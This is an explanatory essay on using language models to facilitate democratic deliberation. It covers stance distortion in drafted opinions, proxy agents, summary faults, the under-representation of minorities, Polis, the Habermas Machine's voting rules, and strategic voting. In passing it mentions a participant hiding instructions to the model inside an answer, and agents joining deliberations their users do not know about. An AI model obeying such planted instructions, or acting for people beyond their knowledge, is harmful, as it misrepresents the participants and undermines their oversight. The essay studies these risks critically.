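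The model's paragraphs may have been more accurate than the participants' own. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of two texts, neither of which perfectly records what the participant thinks. Just over half of those who preferred the model's version said it reflected their opinion better. But participants also said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme, which the model's versions did. Telling a new group of writers about this tendency had no reliable effect on how often they edited the model's text or preferred it to their own.

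Changing the model worked better than warning the writers, although simply instructing it to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly help. The researchers then generated several paragraphs for each writer and used models trained on readers' ratings to choose the one that distorted the writer's stance least. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the chosen paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident. A developer who relies on participants' approval to improve a facilitator could therefore make its restatements less faithful.

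A model can also make people's writing more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who wrote without one. The study was small, but there is a plausible reason its result differs from that of the British experiment. The models in the British experiment had the writer's position to work from and made it sound stronger, whereas a model that receives little more than a question tends to produce a balanced essay. How much participants say before the model starts writing may therefore affect both the size and the direction of the error.

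### An agent that speaks for the person

An organiser could also have an AI agent learn a participant's views once and then take part in any number of deliberations on their behalf. This depends on whether a model can work out what a person cares about, and people's impressions of how well it understands them are a poor guide to that. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people exchange messages with a chatbot for a month, then showed them its account of their values and its attempts to answer as they would. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. But the model's predictions of participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire were only moderately accurate, and tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Participants also complained that it made too much of things they had happened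 to mention.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that uses such agents. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user has set, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It can join a deliberation the user does not know exists. In each one, it writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements, and may add a statement of its own. If a user sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them on the topic. Users can correct anything the agent has written, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them.

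By May 2026, the platform had collected 2,404 opinions from 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, on a measure where 1 means identical in meaning. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents' opinions reflected assumptions about a topic built into the models rather than the users' views.

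This evidence is only suggestive. The sample contained 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users really agree. But if the suspicion is right, counting the agents would overstate support for the models' assumptions, because many apparently separate participants would share one error.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may have missed mistakes. People who approve distorted paragraphs when asked to edit them are unlikely to catch errors in deliberations they never attended. Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it will write in future. The user still has to find and revise each opinion the agent has already submitted elsewhere, which takes more work when the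 agent has been more active.

### Whether withholding help is fairer

People differ greatly in how well they write, so collecting opinions in participants' own words, without the model's help, has risks too. A blank text box favours those who can explain themselves quickly in the organiser's language, and a drafting model or a human reader may well give more weight to a clear argument than to a clumsy one. An organiser who withholds help is therefore also influencing whose views will count.

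There is some evidence for this. In Li and colleagues' experiment, writing alone before the discussion mainly raised the scores of people who were already near the top, whereas the chatbot raised scores at every level. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance changed weak writing most. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually unconfident gained 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who had seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. Readers also thought AI-assisted writers were better educated and richer, and more often took them for native English speakers. If readers discount the opinions of people who seem poor or foreign, hiding these signals could give such people a fairer hearing.

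Some participants write hesitantly because they can't express a firm opinion well, and others because they are unsure. Making the paragraph more confident corrects it for the first group but misreports the views of the second. A model that has only the text can't reliably tell the two groups apart. Its errors would fall mostly on weaker writers, who were supposed to benefit from its help and who may also find it hardest to correct a polished paragraph.

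The argument from unequal skill therefore supports asking people questions more than it supports autocomplete. The chatbot in Li and colleagues' experiment helped participants at every level and left them to write their own messages in the discussion, whereas autocomplete supplies ideas before people have found their own. Mor Naaman, a co-author of the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Participants who struggle to write could also put their thoughts down first, in rough notes or in their first language, and the model could work from those. If the organiser keeps the notes with the polished version, anyone who later doubts the group's statement can see what the participant said before the model helped.

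## Writing a summary of what the group said

The model has to turn the participants' answers into a text short enough to read. If there are only a few dozen answers, it can summarise them all at once. For larger consultations, organisers often have software sort the answers into topics, measure the support for each point, summarise each topic separately and merge the results. If the sorting step files Carla's answer under "supports votes at 16" and drops the rest of it, the final summary cannot include her condition about schools.

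### Faults that a summary can have

The five residents' answers are enough to illustrate the main faults.

| Fault | Sentence in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Three residents support votes at 16 because young people pay tax and will live longest with today's decisions." | Carla gave neither reason, and her support has a condition. |
| False balance | "Residents are evenly divided over votes at 16." | Three are in favour and two against. |
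| Invented agreement | "All the residents want young people to have more say in how the town is run." | Dev and Elsa said nothing of the kind. |
| More moderate wording | "Some residents wondered whether 16 might be a little early." | Elsa said that the vote should come at 18. |
| Sensitivity to order | "Residents mainly discussed whether people who pay tax should have a vote." | The model writes this when Amira's answer comes first, but writes about the duties of an adult when Elsa's does. |

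A one-page summary of thousands of answers has to leave some points out, so it matters whose points those are. False balance is also partly a matter of judgement. Suppose 95 people support a proposal and five oppose it. A summary that gives each side a paragraph makes the opponents look like half the group, but one that divides its space in proportion leaves too little room to explain their reasons. The writer can avoid both problems by explaining each side's reasons properly and stating how many people are on each side. But that requires knowing where everyone stands, and people who answer an open question often don't say whether they are for or against anything.

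### How well summaries represent minorities

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., 2025) measured whether models represent people with unusual opinions less well than other people. Five of its ten questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the United States, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions.

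Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. None of them had contributed to the summaries they rated, so the ratings show whether a summary of other people's opinions also represented theirs.

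The researchers used most of these judgements to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. Its predictions correlated with people's actual judgements at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. They then used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.55 for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but stopped improving after about 100.

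To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on the tariff question and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The first was participants who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. The second was the tenth of opinions that were most isolated from the others. To measure isolation, software represented each opinion as a list of numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings were close together, and calculated how densely other opinions surrounded it. It then divided the average density around the opinion's 20 nearest neighbours by the density around the opinion itself. A result above 1 means that the opinion is more isolated than its neighbours.

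| How the researchers defined the minority | Question | How much lower the minority scored for representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Said they differed from most people | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 |
| Said they differed from most people | AI in people's lives | About 0.02 |
| Outliers | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Outliers | AI in people's lives | 0.04 |
| Outliers | All ten questions | 0.036 |
| Chosen at random, for comparison | All ten questions | 0.001 |

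A gap of 0.036 equals about 0.3 points on the original five-point rating, and a gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points. The average gap for outliers is modest, but it is half as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst models. It ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models. These results give little reason to expect that greater general ability will close the gap, though newer models may do better.

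It is less clear who these minorities were. The two methods of identifying them had an overlap of less than 10%. One participant who claimed to hold a minority opinion was only unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which was a common response. One of the outliers thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race. Neither definition identifies the losing side of a vote, because on tariffs the software looked for outliers separately among supporters, opponents and neutral participants. Dev and Elsa, outvoted three to two, might not count as a minority under either definition. DeliberationJudge may also be less accurate for unusual opinions, since it had fewer similar examples to learn from. The random comparison shows that the size of the groups did not cause the gap, but it can't rule out this kind of error.

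A Canadian government consultation on the national AI strategy provides evidence of larger losses. It received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. The department in charge used several language models to classify the responses, and staff reviewed the work at several stages. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared two of the official summaries, each six sentences long, with the responses of 2,496 people on education and skills and 2,757 people on safety and public trust.

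Mahajan measured how similar in meaning each person's response was to the closest sentence of the summary. The average was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. Using six randomly picked responses in place of the summary gave higher averages, 0.565 and 0.579. This test may be somewhat unfair to the official summaries, because members of the public probably write more like one another than like a government department, whatever their opinions.

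Mahajan counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. The totals, 16.9% for education and 15.3% for trust, mean little by themselves, because about 16% of any normal distribution falls below that cutoff. But the rates varied widely between groups. On trust, 88% of the 193 people who expressed distrust of technology and its oversight were excluded, compared with none of the 503 who wrote about building public trust in AI. On education, 79% of those who criticised how schools adopt technology were excluded, compared with none of those who wrote about workforce skills. Yet fewer than 1% of another critical group, people sceptical about AI in education, were excluded, perhaps because their doubts fitted the question better than a rejection of its premise.

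People who wrote little also fared worse. After Mahajan adjusted for other features of the text, responses in the shortest fifth scored about 0.04 lower than others. Assertive language raised scores by about 0.02, and hedged language also raised them slightly. A participant who writes little is therefore at a disadvantage in the summary, even if the organiser collected the answers without distortion.

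The Canadian summaries also contained softer wording and added claims. In the education summary, a quarter of the 20 concepts that could be matched to responses had become milder. According to the summary, people had emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training, but the responses closest to that sentence wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace training focused on AI. Mahajan classifies this as a reversal of their stance, although it could also be seen as extreme softening. Three of the six sentences, including one that called for public infrastructure to ensure equitable access to opportunities, were inferences that respondents had not directly stated. GPT-4o mini made these classifications, so they are less certain than the differences between groups.

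This evidence doesn't show how much of the distortion came from the AI. Staff took part in the process, and there was no summary by staff alone to compare with the official one. Mahajan notes that government consultations already tend to favour existing policy, and a human writer might have left out the same critics.

### Whether the order of answers matters

The evidence on whether the order of opinions affects a summary is mixed. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues as evidence that order matters, but when they gave two models up to 1,000 opinions, they found no consistent relationship between an opinion's position in the list and how well the summary represented it. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that putting a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first made little difference to summaries of political news.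 But that test measured how many words the summaries shared with a reference text, so it could have missed a change of emphasis.

By contrast, *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which Olabisi and Agrawal sorted tweets by dialect and found that summaries could favour whichever group came first. This may be compatible with the result from Zhu and colleagues, since a model that slightly favours early answers would give one side an advantage only if the answers were sorted by side. An organiser can easily guard against this by shuffling the answers, generating several summaries, and checking any point that appears in only some of them.

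### What a summariser adds to Polis

Polis, an open-source platform begun in 2012, largely avoids the problem of summarising by letting participants vote on each other's words. Participants submit statements of up to 140 characters and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's, but they cannot reply. The software uses the votes to place participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides them into groups. Its report shows which statements distinguish each group and which have support across all of them.

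Such a map also reflects design choices. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Polis looks for between two and five groups, and it reported two in three-quarters of the conversations. It also updates earlier groupings as votes arrive instead of starting afresh. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where the comparison was possible. Neither grouping is necessarily right, but a town told that it has two camps should know that the software cannot report fewer than two.

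Polis also decides which statements people see. For most of its recent history, the chance of showing a statement has depended partly on

((*A* + 1) / (*S* + 2))²

where *A* is the number of people who agreed with it and *S* the number who responded. After ten responses, a statement that everyone agreed with scores (11/12)² and one that everyone disagreed with scores (1/12)². If they are equal in other respects, the first gets 121 times the weight of the second. A programming error removed this preference between March 2025 and July 2026, when every statement had the same chance.

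A Polis report is close to the raw data, and an official may need an expert to spend dozens of hours interpreting it. In 2023, the platform's developers tested whether Anthropic's model Claude could do some of this work. They gave it comments and votes from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, about how to improve the area. Claude sorted the comments into topics, summarised where people agreed and disagreed, and wrote new statements that it predicted would win broad support. The developers thought the summaries matched their own analysis, though some were vague.

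The developers also identified the main risks, which were that a model might invent details or let political bias from its training affect what it emphasises, and that people would find it hard to notice what it had left out. They proposed citing comments in support of each claim, showing the summaries to participants, and having a model flag the comments that a summary represented worst. They were more cautious about machine-written statements, and asked how many a conversation should contain, how to tell participants about them, and how much machine influence is acceptable in a process meant to bring out human opinions. They firmly rejected replacing participants with a model's predictions of their votes.

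*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) compares Claude's statements with the ones residents had agreed on most. Claude wrote that the town could use continued investment in infrastructure, and that everyone wants a safe and thriving community. Residents had agreed by 143 votes to 4 that "too many developers who benefit financially are calling the shots", and by 509 to 23 that officials should not vote on projects to which they have connections. They had also complained about cable companies overcharging. Claude's statements left out these conflicts and mostly called on "we", the community, to act, whereas residents had made demands of local government.

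Much of this loss came from how the statements were written. Claude worked from its own earlier summary, which noted that people agreed about topics such as traffic but left out what they had agreed on. Claude was also told to write statements likely to win consensus, and vague ones often do. Connor fears that such statements create "illusions of consensus", but nobody asked residents whether they agreed with these. Six statements from an early model are also weak evidence about current systems.

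Bowling Green later hosted a much larger deployment. According to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, nearly 8,000 residents contributed 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, residents used Polis from 14 February to 17 March 2025. Jigsaw's Sensemaker, a tool that runs on Google's Gemini, then grouped the ideas by theme, measured agreement on each and wrote a public report within minutes. Because residents had voted on the original ideas, someone with the data could check the report's claims about popularity. This is a substantial advantage over having a model estimate support from written answers alone.

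### One statement or a map of positions

A group can publish a single statement of its common ground, or a map showing several positions and who holds them. Tessler and colleagues think that voting on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind people's views, which a group needs to find agreement. Rogier de la Rive Box, one of Connor's sources and the leader of a civic association near Amsterdam, had a similar complaint. He stopped using Polis after one trial because he could see no connection between the statements it grouped as consensus, which he thought required people to talk to one another. A single text can explain how points fit together, and it gives members something definite to accept or amend.

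But a single statement is more dangerous than a map when the writer gets it wrong. Someone who reads only the text about a safe and thriving community learns nothing about the dispute over developers, while a map would at least show that there are different groups.

Another option is to publish a small selection of participants' own opinions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of doing this fairly. One widely used rule, justified representation, protects large groups. If an organiser selects seven opinions to represent 700 people, any 100 people who support the same opinion must include at least one who supports a selected opinion. Two very popular opinions may satisfy this rule and leave the other five unconstrained, so a stricter version requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of people. The selection can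 still contain near-duplicates, and a view held by only 30 people has no guaranteed place, but the opinions appear in participants' own words. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which participants felt better represented by a selection method of this general kind than by the Polis summary.

The better choice depends on what the group needs the text for. Members who have to act together or negotiate terms eventually need one text. When a consultation only informs somebody else's decision, there is much less reason to make participants agree, and the decision-maker needs to know how they differ. A small group can write one text that also records its differences. The five residents could report that three of them support votes at 16, one of those only if schools first teach how government works, and that two oppose it, and then give all five reasons. All five could endorse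 that statement without changing sides.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policymakers that takes the reporting of disagreement further by treating a failure to converge as a result in its own right. A model first proposes a list of people whom a policy would affect, each with a demographic background and a set of values. Language-model agents then argue for their positions. Every objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it counts as conceded if nobody answers it. This resembles the IETF's rule that a majority cannot simply ignore an objection. The final report gives the reasons for each surviving position and evaluates the proposals against several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

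The people in these debates are simulated, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues state that nobody should treat the results as a public consultation. Their form of report would suit real participants too, because it lets a facilitator finish its work without producing agreement. But the facilitator still has influence. In *KITA AI*, the model decides who takes part in the disagreement unless the user supplies the list of people, and the researchers point out that no later step can recover a voice missing from the start.

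## Choosing which statement to show the group

A model can write many drafts from the same opinions, and each may leave readers with a different impression of the group, so someone has to decide which draft the members see. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine chooses by holding an election among the drafts, with a model predicting most of the votes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on more than 5,000 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Much of the later research on machine-written group statements builds on their work or tries to correct it.

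### How the Habermas Machine works

The system combines two language models with a voting rule. Each member of a group, usually of five, spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. A generative model uses all the opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A personalised reward model then takes one member's opinion and one candidate at a time and scores how strongly that member is likely to agree. Sorting the candidates by score gives a predicted ranking for each member, and the voting rule combines these rankings to choose a winner.

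The system repeats this until it has several winners, typically four. The members then rank these themselves, and their rankings decide, under the same voting rule, which statement goes forward to the critique round. By the time they vote, the system has discarded 60 of the 64 drafts it wrote.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. One draft beats another if more members prefer it, and a draft that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no draft does, because the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The winner then depends on chains of victories. A chain from A to C through B is only as strong as its narrowest victory, and A ranks above C if A's strongest chain to C is stronger than C's strongest chain to A. The researchers chose this rule because very similar drafts should not split the vote under it, which matters when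 one model has written them all.

Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The generative model has 70 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it further on group statements that participants had rated as high in quality. These came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. The reward model is much smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters. It learned from participants' rankings, which the researchers split into pairs. If it gives statement *s* a score of *r*(*s*), then the probability that a member prefers *s* to another statement *t* is:

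e^*r*(*s*) / (e^*r*(*s*) + e^*r*(*t*))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

This training rewards statements that people like, whether or not they are accurate about people's views. People also approve texts that misrepresent them, as Röttger and colleagues found with single paragraphs.

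### How much the election contributes

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system at a time and measure how much worse the system performs, to find out which parts matter. Looking back in 2026, Tessler and colleagues attributed most of the Habermas Machine's success in winning endorsement to the simulated election (the reward model and the voting rule together).

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's predecessor, which also generated 16 candidates and used a reward model to choose one. The paper compares this system with the same fine-tuned model without the selection step, and with an ordinary Chinchilla model that received only a prompt. On questions that divided the group, the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8%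 of rounds. The versions without selection did so in 31.6% to 33.8% of rounds, so fine-tuning alone did not improve this measure. But fine-tuning raised individual ratings more than selection did. Selection may therefore help mainly by picking statements that the last dissenters can accept.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements depended on the opinions of the particular group. They left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input without telling the group, then asked everyone to rate the result. Excluded members agreed with the statement about half a point less on a seven-point scale than included members did, though both rated its quality about the same, so the statements did reflect what people contributed. The gap may be small because excluded members often shared the views of someone whose opinion the model had read. Still, a member can approve a group statement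 to which they contributed nothing.

### The contest with human mediators

In the best-known test of the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues compared its statements with ones that people had written. They recruited 439 people for 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. Mediators received training and could earn a substantial bonus for writing statements that their group preferred. In each round, the other members compared the mediator's statement with the machine's, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

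The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and longer statements tended to get better rankings and ratings. After the researchers adjusted for length, members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. A group of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and more logical than the mediators'. They also thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better and were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

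These raters did not find the machine's statements to be fairer summaries, more likely to include the minority's view, or less polarising. These qualities matter most for judging machine influence, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there was none.

Three conditions also made it easier for the machine to reach the headline figure. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. There was no critique round, so they could not show the group a draft and correct it, as Quaker clerks and many mediators do to reach an acceptable text. Each human statement also competed with the winner of a simulated election among 16 drafts. The result is good evidence that the system can write a better-liked first draft than a motivated amateur, but not that it would do better than a skilled mediator who could work with the group for an afternoon.

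### One set of scores and three winners

The aggregation rule can decide which statement wins. Suppose the model writes three drafts for the five residents discussing votes at 16 and predicts how strongly each resident would agree with each draft, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Draft | Amira | Ben | Carla | Dev | Elsa | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Lower the voting age to 16. | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
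| B. Lower it once schools teach how government works. | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| C. Keep it at 18 for now and improve the teaching. | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |

Three residents prefer A to B and A to C, so A wins under majority comparison and therefore under the Schulze method. B has the highest total. C has the best worst case, because nobody scores it below 4. All three results come from the same scores, so choosing between them means judging how much Dev and Elsa's strong objections should count against the wishes of the other three.

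Now suppose the model has overlooked that Carla supports votes at 16 only if schools teach how government works first. With her true score for A, which is 5, she prefers B, as do Dev and Elsa, and B wins the majority comparison by three to two. This one wrong prediction changed "the group's view" from a conditional reform to an unconditional one.

This mistake would not have changed the choice under the other two rules, but a different error of two points could change it under either one. If Dev's true score for A were 3, A would have the highest total, by 25 to 24. If Ben's true score for C were 2, B would have the highest minimum score.

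Such errors may also affect some people more than others. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues compare a reward model that mispredicts certain members' preferences to a confusing ballot paper, and warn that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest showing members the predictions so that they can correct them, which Carla could do in a few seconds. The system could also ask a member for more information when a prediction is uncertain, they suggest. A larger model is not necessarily more accurate at this task. The small reward model predicted preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model with no special training for the task, though current models may do better.

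### Choosing how much to favour the least satisfied

Bakker and colleagues used a formula that includes the highest-total and best-worst-case rules as special cases. If *u*ᵢ is the predicted agreement of member *i*, and there are *n* members, the group's welfare is:

*W* = [(1/*n*) × Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality. At α = 0, *W* is the average score, which economists call utilitarian welfare. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the least satisfied member matters. This extreme is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the rule instead takes the *n*th root of the product of the scores. With the scores in the table, B wins at α = 0 and α = 1, and C overtakes it once α rises a little above 3.

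Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of α matters in practice by letting the system select statements under three settings (average, product and worst case) and asking group members to rate the results. They found no reliable differences of the expected kind. Only one comparison clearly differed from chance, and its result was the opposite of what was expected. Statements chosen for their average score did better for the least satisfied member than statements chosen specifically for that member's benefit.

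Bakker and colleagues suspect that the three rules favoured much the same statements, because even the average-score rule helped dissenters. If all 16 drafts are mild compromises, every rule will pick a mild compromise. Inaccurate predictions could also have hidden a real difference between the rules. A rule can only choose among the available drafts, so an organiser who wants to protect a minority has to look at how the model generates the drafts as well as how the system combines the scores.

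The Habermas Machine later replaced this formula with rankings. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which is doubtful, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid the first problem and limit the second, but they don't record that Dev and Elsa object to A far more strongly than the others object to B.

### Whether the rule can protect a minority

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Schulze method is unsuited to finding common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In the 2024 experiments, however, Tessler and colleagues estimated how much each member's opinion influenced the meaning of the group statement, and found that minorities, who made up 29% of members on average, had 29% of the influence on the first draft. Chooi and colleagues point out that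 this is an average across many groups, so it doesn't guarantee any influence to the minority in a particular group.

They propose a guarantee from the 1980s called the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed. It gives every coalition a power of veto in proportion to its size. Let *T* be a coalition's share of the members, and *S* the share of the drafts that all its members prefer to some draft *x*. The coalition can block *x* if:

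*S* > 1 − *T*

Dev and Elsa are two-fifths of the residents, and both prefer B and C to A. They can block A because the share of drafts they prefer to it (2/3) is greater than the share of residents outside the pair (3/5). The other three residents can block C in the same way. No group can block B, so it is the only draft left, and correcting Carla's score doesn't change this.

However, this guarantee depends on how often the model writes each kind of draft. Suppose it had produced eight near-copies of A, one B and one C. The three supporters would then prefer 80% of the drafts to B and could block B. Dev and Elsa could no longer block every version of A. Under the Schulze method, extra copies would not have helped A. Chooi and colleagues accept that the range of drafts must be broadly acceptable to members, and suggest using a politically moderate model or generating drafts from the perspectives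 of randomly chosen members.

They also see a danger in ignoring how common a draft is. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which members regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it, just as it would if there were only two drafts. A proportional veto would let the minority block it, because 99 of the 100 statements would be better for them.

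To find an acceptable statement, their method generates a large number of drafts, picks a member at random, removes the draft that this member likes least, and repeats until one is left. The number of drafts it needs does not grow with the population, but it is large if the guarantee must hold in every possible case. Their formula gives about 10,800 drafts for a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, compared with the Habermas Machine's 16. Nobody could read that many, so a model would have to predict the vetoes, and its mistakes would matter again. In simulations with preferences generated by ChatGPT, their method worked well, while the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far from meeting the standard.

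Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object to leaving fairness until after the drafts exist, and instead apply a fairness rule while the text is being written. Organisers have traditionally held power by setting the options for a vote, and a language model that writes all the candidates takes over some of that power. In Blair and Larson's method, a language model represents each member and estimates how likely that member would be to use each possible next word or part of a word. A sentence's score is its overall likelihood for the member it suits least, and the system searches for the sentence with the highest score. The method produced better worst-case results than the Habermas Machine. It still relies on a model of each member, though, and a sentence that someone would be likely to write is not always one they would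 accept on behalf of a group.

### Representing people with several statements

A group that doesn't need a single text can use several statements instead of choosing one winner. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write a small set of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. Their standard, balanced justified representation, is stricter than the justified representation others have used to select participants' own opinions. It also covers every statement anyone could write.

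Suppose that five statements have to represent 100 people, with each representing 20. The set fails the standard if some group of at least 20 people would all rate one other statement at or above a certain level but all rate their assigned statements below it. To prevent this, the procedure asks a model for the statement that would best satisfy some group of 20, judged by the group's least satisfied member. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats the process with the remaining 80.

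Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the standard if the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. Real models do neither. When the researchers had GPT-4o predict how people would rate statements about abortion, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

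The researchers tried the whole procedure on abortion policy in August 2024. They collected opinions from 100 Americans, produced five statements, and asked another 100 people to rate them. Three statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers matched each statement to 20 people, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

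Much of this high figure comes from the general approach of offering five statements. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five statements, 78 people gave the same high ratings. The full procedure had a clearer advantage in limiting the size of dissatisfied coalitions. Its largest had five members, compared with nine for the simple prompt, although a coalition would have needed 20 to have a justified complaint. These checks covered only the ten statements in the survey, so they could not rule out a better statement that nobody had written.

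Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, replace the assumption of a perfect model with one that allows for errors. Their guarantee weakens gradually as the model's predictions get worse, and the procedure can be run without knowing how large the errors are. They also limit the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, their rule gives nine-tenths of the words to the majority's opinion. This avoids false balance, but like any proportional summary, it can leave a small minority little room for its reasons.

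Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that does not require trusting the model. Participants could vote on one another's statements as well as the machine's, and the organiser would adopt the machine's set only if no participant's statement revealed a violation. Real votes would then replace predictions where mistakes matter most, but participants would have to read and rate many more statements.

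### Members who misreport their views

All of these methods depend on people saying what they think. A member who understands the aggregation rule may get a result she prefers by exaggerating. If the statement with the highest total wins, Amira can score B at 1 instead of 6, which cuts its total to 19 and makes her favourite, A, the winner. If the statement with the highest minimum score wins, she can score C at 1, and the group will get B, which she prefers to C.

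Rankings limit how much people can exaggerate, because nobody can rank a draft lower than last, but they don't prevent it. With Carla's true scores, B wins under the Schulze method. If Amira and Ben both pretend that B is their last choice, B still beats A, but C now beats B and A beats C. These majorities form a cycle, and the method rules out B and leaves A and C tied. Amira and Ben have given up a guaranteed compromise for an even chance of getting their favorite draft or their least favorite. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any voting rule that always names a single winner and allows at least three options to win, unless one person decides the result.

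In the Habermas Machine, it is harder to see how a member could gain by misstating an opinion. Members write opinions, and the reward model turns these into votes on drafts that most members never read. Elsa could claim to want the voting age raised to 21 in the hope that the model would treat 18 as the compromise. This might work, or the model might predict that no draft could satisfy her and produce one that suits the others. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on sincere opinions and that its complexity makes the effects of insincere ones difficult to predict. That uncertainty protects a group that meets once, but it gives less protection against an organised interest group that takes part repeatedly or practises on its own copy of the system. Fish and colleagues mention a cruder attack, in which a participant hides instructions to the model in an answer.

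Newer methods have not solved the problem of strategic voting. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies several rules for letting groups block an option, also assumes that voters are truthful and leaves open how well its rules would work if they weren't. Participants in the published Habermas Machine experiments had little reason to lie because nothing depended on the outcome. People would have a reason to lie if a council used such a system to set a budget.

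### Why an explicit rule is still useful

Given these weaknesses, an organiser might prefer to skip the election and ask a capable model for a statement that everyone can accept. A simple prompt of this kind did nearly as well as the full procedure in the abortion trial. But in deciding what to include, the model also applies some rule for weighing Dev and Elsa against the other three residents, and neither the residents nor the organiser can find out what that rule was.

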